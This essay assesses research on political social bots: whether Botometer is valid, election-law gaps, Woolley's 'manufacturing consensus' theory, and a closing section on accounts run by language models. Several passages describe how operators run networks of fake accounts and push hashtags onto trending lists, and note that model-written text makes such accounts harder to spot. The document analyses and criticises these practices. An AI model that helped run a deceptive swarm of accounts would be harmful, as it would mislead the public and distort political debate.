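Gallwitz and Kreil (2022), in *Investigating the Validity of Botometer-based Social Bot Studies*, conclude that studies using Botometer to find social bots have investigated only false positives. In April 2018, at the 0.5 threshold, Botometer flagged 47 percent of the members of Congress on Twitter as bots. A year later it flagged only 0.4 percent, possibly because its developers had added those accounts to the training data. Gallwitz and Kreil also inspected by hand 109 flagged followers of German political parties and 121 flagged accounts from a study of vaccine tweets. They found five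 harmless automated accounts in the vaccine sample and no malicious social bots in either sample.

They also object that the method is circular, because a researcher who chooses a threshold is in effect assuming how common bots are, which is what the study should find out. If the error rates are known, the researcher can avoid this by subtracting the false-positive rate from the share of accounts flagged, then dividing the result by the detection rate minus the false-positive rate. In the first invented example, subtracting 5 percent from 5.85 percent and dividing by 85 percent gives the correct answer of 1 percent.

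However, the formula reduces Woolley and Guilbeault's 10 percent to about 6 percent if the tool wrongly flags one person in twenty as a bot, and to zero if it wrongly flags one in ten. They did not measure the error rate in their own sample, and they describe no hand check of the flagged accounts, so their count doesn't establish how many bots there were.

Cresci, Yang and colleagues, who include two of Botometer's developers, replied in *Demystifying Misconceptions in Social Bots Research* (2023) that public figures' accounts are unrepresentative because social media teams often run them. They also criticised Gallwitz and Kreil for changing their labelling criteria, for example by counting automatic news feeds as human, and for condemning a whole field after testing one tool.

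This last objection is right. Gallwitz and Kreil did not examine the 2016 election accounts, and Stukal and colleagues' work on Russia used hand-labelled accounts and its own classifier. But the two sides nearly agree on what matters most for Woolley's counts, which is how reliably bots can be detected. Cresci and colleagues write that bot detection is "nowhere near to being a solved problem", that no tool can find every kind of bot, and that researchers should always check a sample by hand.

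### Accounts run by language models

Posting rates are even less useful for identifying bots now that a language model can write different messages for many accounts that each post infrequently. *Automated Disinformation and Malicious AI Swarms* (2026) recommends checking whether an account's identity is consistent across text, pictures and other cues, rather than relying on repeated text or posting frequency.

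*TRACE-Bot* (Wang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes a detector that combines profile data, scores from programs that detect AI-written text, and the order in which an account posts, reposts and replies. Wang, Lin and colleagues report accuracies of 98.46 and 97.50 percent on two public data sets, one of which came from a simulation. But according to *Account-History Features for Social Bot Detection* (2026), there is no public collection of confirmed, hand-labelled accounts run by language models. Without one, it is hard to know how well such a detector would work on bots that nobody has yet identified.

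Even a detector that really was that accurate would flag more people than bots if bots were rare enough. In the invented sample with 1,000 bots, one that correctly classified 98 percent of bots and 98 percent of humans would flag 980 bots and 1,980 people.

Researchers have also used language models as detectors. *MAG-Bot* (2026) uses several models to examine an account's behaviour, context and language separately, then another to judge whether the account is a bot. This method catches some bots that a single model misses, but it also mistakenly flags more institutional accounts, as BotOrNot did with @BarackObama.

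### What the counts meant for election law

In *Algorithms, bots, and political communication in the US 2016 election* (2018), Howard, Woolley and the legal scholar Ryan Calo examine how election law applies to political bots. They mostly identify gaps in the rules, concentrating on coordination, solicitation and disclaimers, and offer few specific proposals.

Coordination matters because US law can limit what people give to a candidate but not what they spend independently to support one. Spending coordinated with the candidate counts as a contribution. Bots could let a campaign and an outside group push the same messages without visible contact, so Howard and colleagues argue that reforms of the coordination rules must take such technology into account. They add that coordination is difficult to prove without data from the platforms, which had shown little interest in helping.

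Solicitation rules restrict who may ask whom for money. Some political committees may ask only their own staff and shareholders, so a bot that messages strangers could break that rule. The risk was largely hypothetical, since Woolley and his coauthors had found no major politician who admitted to soliciting through bots.

In 2006, the Federal Election Commission, which enforces campaign finance law, exempted most unpaid internet communication from its disclaimer rules. A campaign had to state who paid for an expensive video when it showed the video on television, but not when it spread the same video through bots on Twitter.

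The legal questions about coordination, solicitation and disclaimers don't depend on how many bots there were or whether the ratio was really 5 to 1. Coordination depends on an agreement between people, solicitation on who asks for money, and disclaimers on who paid. Investigators could look for contracts and invoices, and the same evidence would matter if paid staff had posted by hand. Bot detection would help them decide where to look. It matters much more for a law that requires bots to identify themselves, such as California's, because the authorities then have to prove that a program runs the account.

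## Can a few people simulate mass opinion?

Woolley thought that people could mistake bots for public opinion, though even an exact count of the bots in the 2016 election would not show whether anyone did. In the abstract of *Automating Power*, he wrote that politicians used bots to create "false impressions of popularity". By 2017 he and Guilbeault had expanded this into a theory called manufacturing consensus, which was also the title of his dissertation. According to the theory, bots create an illusion of popularity around a candidate or idea, and that illusion can win real support. The name plays on "manufacturing consent", Edward Herman and Noam Chomsky's account of how the mass media help control public opinion.

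The wording became more careful between the two works. In 2017 Woolley and Guilbeault wrote that the illusion "can spur actual support through a bandwagon effect". In the dissertation, Woolley says that people create the illusion with the *intention* of causing such an effect, which could be true even if the effect never occurred.

The theory assumes that one operator can cheaply run many accounts that other people take for separate individuals. It also assumes that users, journalists and the algorithms that pick trending topics treat the resulting numbers as support, and that this apparent support brings news coverage or real supporters. Woolley has good evidence that accounts were cheap to run, but very little that apparent support turned into real support.

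### What the fieldwork can show

Woolley followed the American campaigns from February to November 2016 and interviewed more than 40 people, including campaign staff, journalists and "digital constituents", his term for private citizens who used bots in politics. He knocked on doors in New York for Bernie Sanders and made calls in Detroit for Hillary Clinton, but was turned away twice from Donald Trump's headquarters.

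This is a good way to learn about something that campaigns have reason to hide. The Federal Election Commission does not track campaign subcontractors' spending in detail, so public accounts may not show bot purchases. One interviewee, whom Woolley calls Jane, worked for the Republican National Committee. She told him that bots were a common tactic in campaigns at every level, but she thought using them to boost candidates wasted money, because "likes and retweets don't equal votes". Others with inside knowledge of the 2016 campaigns suggested that any bots were bought through consultants, but they could not give him convincing evidence.

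Interviews like these show what builders intended and what they believed they had achieved, but not what voters did. Woolley says that his study "does not make causal inferences". But elsewhere in the dissertation he writes that bots gave Trump an appearance of legitimacy and popularity that "undoubtedly had effect throughout his campaign", a causal claim that interviews with bot builders can't establish.

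He also became more confident about who ran the bots. In 2017 Woolley and Guilbeault wrote that bots built by ordinary citizens "probably" accounted for the largest spread of propaganda, while conceding that nobody knew exactly who was responsible for the manipulation. In the dissertation, Woolley repeated the sentence without "probably".

### A thousand accounts with few readers

One bot builder asked Woolley to imagine a person who automates an account to tweet every minute, and then the same person with a thousand accounts. Those accounts would produce 1.44 million tweets a day. Twitter reported that people in the United States sent a billion tweets about the election between August 2015 and 7 November 2016, or roughly 2.2 million a day. One person with a thousand automated accounts could therefore have posted about two-thirds as many tweets a day as the whole country sent about the election.

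Some real operators had ambitions of this kind. Woolley met a retired software engineer in the Midwest, whom he calls Olaf. Olaf kept several servers at home and claimed to run several thousand political accounts. The accounts he showed Woolley had each tweeted hundreds of thousands of times. Most of the other private citizens Woolley interviewed ran between ten and two hundred accounts.

In April 2016 the Republican strategist Patrick Ruffini published a list of nearly 500 accounts in a suspected botnet that was promoting Trump and attacking his rival Ted Cruz. By his count, the accounts had sent almost 2 million tweets in a month, or about 130 a day each, which is less than a tenth of the builder's rate. Producing a large volume of tweets was clearly not the hard part of simulating mass opinion on Twitter in 2016.

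Reaching people was harder. A tweet appears in the timelines of an account's followers, and other users may find it by searching for a hashtag, opening a trending topic or looking up someone it mentions. Most of the accounts on Ruffini's list had no followers. If each of the builder's thousand accounts had five human followers, they could reach at most 5,000 people through timelines, however often they posted. A single tweet from a politician with a million followers could reach 200 times as many. One of Woolley's interviewees had tracked a smear campaign in which hundreds of bots spread rumours about one person. The bots largely failed to pass as a crowd of real attackers because their accounts were new and had no followers.

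In *Bots and Political Influence*, Murthy, Powell and colleagues (2016) asked 12 volunteers to open new Twitter accounts and comment on three political broadcasts before the British general election of May 2015. Half of the accounts had software that automatically followed and retweeted people who used the programme's hashtag. The researchers expected to make a significant difference to the conversation, but none of the accounts gained any retweets or mentions. The accounts with bots attracted slightly more followers, though the most successful had only 12.

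Murthy and colleagues attribute the failure to a lack of several kinds of capital. The new accounts had no followers and no history of taking part in these conversations, and the researchers had neither the money nor the expertise to get better bots. They refused to use hijacked accounts, which come with an existing audience, because this would have been unethical and against Twitter's rules. They suspect that researchers may be unable to study the most effective bots.

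Woolley and Howard summarised the experiment as showing that bot campaigns need significant social, temporal and monetary capital to manipulate opinion. That goes a little too far, because a failed attempt with little capital does not show that a well-funded one would succeed. Murthy and colleagues call theirs "a very small experiment", and they tested whether automation could win attention for an unknown person, not whether a thousand accounts could pass for a movement. Still, the result is some evidence against the idea that bots let almost anyone spread propaganda, since cheap accounts are of limited use without the means to reach an audience.

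Time also seems to matter. According to Murthy and colleagues' summary, the 130-bot Syrian botnet gained significant influence only in the last third of its life.

More retweets do not necessarily bring new readers either. In *Not the Bots You Are Looking For*, Boichak, Hemsley and colleagues (2021) distinguish a message's scale, or how many times it is retweeted, from its range, or whether it reaches new audiences. They took 100 tweets by candidates in the 2016 American election and 100 from the 2017 German election, with all their retweets, and scored the retweeting accounts with Botometer. They used growth in the candidate's followers while the tweet was spreading as a sign of new audiences. They conclude that bots increase scale but rarely range. The United States was a partial exception, because tweets with higher average bot scores were also associated with more new followers there.

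Their regression does not fully support the claim about scale. A higher average bot score was associated with fewer retweets in the American sample and made no significant difference in the German one. In both countries, retweet totals were higher when the same accounts retweeted a message more than once. The American result on followers is also uncertain, because the model does not control for how long people kept sharing a tweet. When sharing lasted for weeks, the candidate had more time to gain followers for any reason, including television coverage.

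Bots may nevertheless have more reach than ordinary people. *Bots are less central than verified accounts during contentious political events* (González-Bailón and De Domenico, 2021) found that verified accounts were significantly more visible than unverified bots, but that bots attracted more attention than ordinary human accounts. *Bots, disinformation, and the first impeachment of U.S. President Donald Trump* found that a small number of bots produced a disproportionate share of the tweets and had a very large combined following. Bots promoting the QAnon conspiracy theory had less impact per account, probably because so many of their followers already shared their politics.

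### Passing for separate people

The accounts on Ruffini's list did not convincingly imitate a crowd. They copied one another's messages and mixed political tweets with advertisements. Hundreds of them sent the same tweet, urging people who had received automated phone calls from the Cruz campaign to report the campaign to the Federal Communications Commission. Many disappeared or went quiet soon after he published the list.

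Woolley and Guilbeault cite research showing that people are bad at recognising bots. A user who comes across one of these accounts sees a name, a picture and an angry message about Ted Cruz, and has little reason to be suspicious. Ruffini, however, put the accounts side by side in a spreadsheet, which makes copied text obvious. An operator may therefore fool many users for a while and still fail as soon as one person compares the accounts.

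Some builders told Woolley that they tried to influence Twitter's trending algorithm rather than fool users directly. They said they ran accounts with no profile picture, biography or significant following, which constantly posted a chosen hashtag to get it listed as a trend. Users would then see the hashtag in the list without seeing the accounts that had put it there, and reporters might write about it. These accounts did not need followers or a human appearance, but the plan depended on Twitter failing to filter them out. Woolley reports the builders' reasoning without testing how often the plan worked.

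Studies of bots' reach don't settle this question either. In the Annenberg School for Communication's *Twitter Bots May Not Be as Influential as You Think*, Sandra González-Bailón says that her results cast doubt on whether bots can dominate the flow of information, but that hijacked hashtags and manipulated rankings need further study.

### Who takes the numbers for support?

Even without bots, retweet counts can overstate how many people are sharing a message. In Boichak and colleagues' data, one tweet by Alice Weidel, a leader of the far-right party Alternative for Germany, received 1,212 retweets from only 266 accounts. Counting each retweet as a different person would have overestimated her support more than fourfold.

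Woolley thinks journalists made this kind of mistake with Trump. He describes a cycle in which bots boosted Trump's tweets, Trump cited his numbers as proof of support that the polls had missed, and news outlets reported the numbers as a sign of his popularity. Trump did cite them, but some reporters questioned them. In one of Woolley's own examples, a January 2017 story about Trump reaching 20 million followers, CNN warned readers that some of the followers were bots or dormant accounts. The Daily Caller and the National Review covered Ruffini's list as a story about fake support for Trump.

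The forecasts are another problem for the theory. If simulated popularity had badly misled the press about Trump's standing with voters, journalists should have overrated his chances, but as Woolley recounts, most pundits and pollsters expected Clinton to win. Bots might still have helped Trump look like a serious candidate during the primaries, when there was less polling and more doubt about him. That claim is narrower and would need evidence from those months.

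### Does apparent support win real support?

Simulated opinion might influence real opinion in two ways. One is the bandwagon effect, in which people support a candidate because they think many others do. This is plausible in a crowded primary, where voters and donors don't want to waste their support on someone who cannot win. The other is agenda setting, a theory that Maxwell McCombs and Donald Shaw developed from a study of the 1968 presidential campaign. They argued that the more the media cover an issue, the more important voters think it is. Woolley suggests that bots could influence what the media decide to cover.

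Woolley's best source on this, a strategist he calls Cassidy who did contract work for Trump, said the campaign set out to control the media's agenda. But the method Cassidy described was to move so fast and talk so loudly that reporters could not keep up. A candidate who says something outrageous every day will get plenty of coverage without any bots. Woolley cites a Harvard report that Trump received 15 percent more coverage than Clinton, but his evidence does not separate the bots' contribution to that coverage from Trump's own.

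The best evidence on voters comes from a study of Russian accounts. In *Exposure to the Russian Internet Research Agency foreign influence campaign on Twitter*, Eady, Paskhalis and colleagues (2023) surveyed 1,496 American Twitter users more than once during the 2016 campaign and collected the posts that appeared in their timelines. In the last month of the campaign, each user's timeline contained an average of four posts a day from the Russian accounts, compared with 106 from national news media and 35 from politicians. The average overstates the typical user's exposure, because one percent of the users, about 15 people, accounted for 70 percent of all exposures to the Russian accounts. The typical user had none in a given week.

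The people who saw most of these posts were also unlikely to be swayed by them. Strong Republicans, most of whom presumably intended to vote for Trump anyway, were exposed to about nine times as many of the posts as Democrats or independents. Eady and colleagues found no meaningful relationship between exposure and changes in people's attitudes, polarization or voting.

In this study, one percent of the Russian accounts supplied 89 percent of the Russian posts that users were exposed to, meaning posts that appeared in their timelines, whether or not they read them. The operation owed its reach to a few invented people with large audiences rather than to a simulated crowd, since most of its other accounts added almost nothing. The study does not test political bots directly, because the Internet Research Agency employed people to write under false names.

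In a 2020 chapter, Woolley accepted that research demonstrating large offline effects of bots "remains slim" and that few researchers had connected bots directly to election results. He also mentioned an experiment in which exposure to Twitter bots with opposing views made participants more polarized. If that result generalizes, a fake crowd might strengthen its opponents' views instead of winning them over.

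### Effects that a voter survey would miss

Defenders of the theory can reply that bots need not influence voters directly. If bots push a false rumour into the trending list and television reporters then discuss it for a week, voters who never use Twitter will hear it too. A study that compares exposed with unexposed Twitter users would find little difference between them, because television has reached both groups. A wave of abuse from bots might also lead a journalist to drop a story, as some reportedly did after the #thelist attacks. Voters cannot say in a survey how a story they never saw would have affected them.

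Woolley and Guilbeault call it a straw man to dismiss bots because nobody can trace votes directly to them. They ask instead whether bots can influence the flow of political information. That is a reasonable question, but a positive answer would not show that bots had simulated mass opinion, because a bot can pass on a rumour without anybody concluding that the public believes it.

The indirect routes also need their own evidence. In 2020 Woolley cited his 2017 paper with Guilbeault as finding that politicians, pundits and journalists often share content from bots when it matches their views. But that paper's network analysis does not sort the people who retweeted bots by occupation. A better test would check whether news coverage of a topic rises after bots begin to push it, or whether the bots are following the news. Twitter's removal of fake followers in July 2018 may offer another test.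 If journalists had been treating follower counts as a sign of support, they should have paid less attention afterwards to the politicians who lost the most followers.

Some of the more advanced builders told Woolley that they wanted to confuse people more than convert them, leaving a gap that the loudest group could fill. Confusing people might be easier than creating a bandwagon, and a survey about voting could miss the effect. But this is hardly manufacturing *consensus*, since it doesn't persuade people that everyone agrees.

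### What language models change

Language models make the biggest difference to whether accounts can pass as separate people. The accounts on Ruffini's list were recognizable because they repeated the same text, and accounts run by a model don't have to do that. Better prose would not hide other traces, such as when the accounts were created. One of Trump's tweets in Boichak and colleagues' sample had about 28,000 retweets, and 5,702 of the retweeting accounts were created in the same three days.

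Models also make accounts cheaper to run, but mostly by reducing costs that were already low. An operator still has to obtain the accounts, get them past the platform's checks and find them an audience. The greater saving may be in time. Murthy and colleagues' volunteers joined in for three broadcasts as strangers. Software that writes sensibly could take part in the same discussion every week for a year, and some of its accounts might gain real followers.

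Language models do little to make fake follower counts and likes more convincing, because these contain no text. The models matter more where people judge opinion by reading it, such as in the comments under an article or the responses to a government consultation. A reporter who samples twenty comments to gauge public opinion could be reading one person's work. If this becomes common, people may start to ignore real crowds online too, which would make fake ones less persuasive but also hurt genuine movements.

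None of this shows that apparent support produces real support. Nor do experiments in which a chatbot changes someone's mind, because a chatbot can persuade with a good argument even when the person knows it is a machine. A simulated crowd can do without good arguments, but people have to believe its members exist. To test the effect of apparent support, researchers would have to show people the same message with different amounts of it and see whether that alone changed anyone's view.
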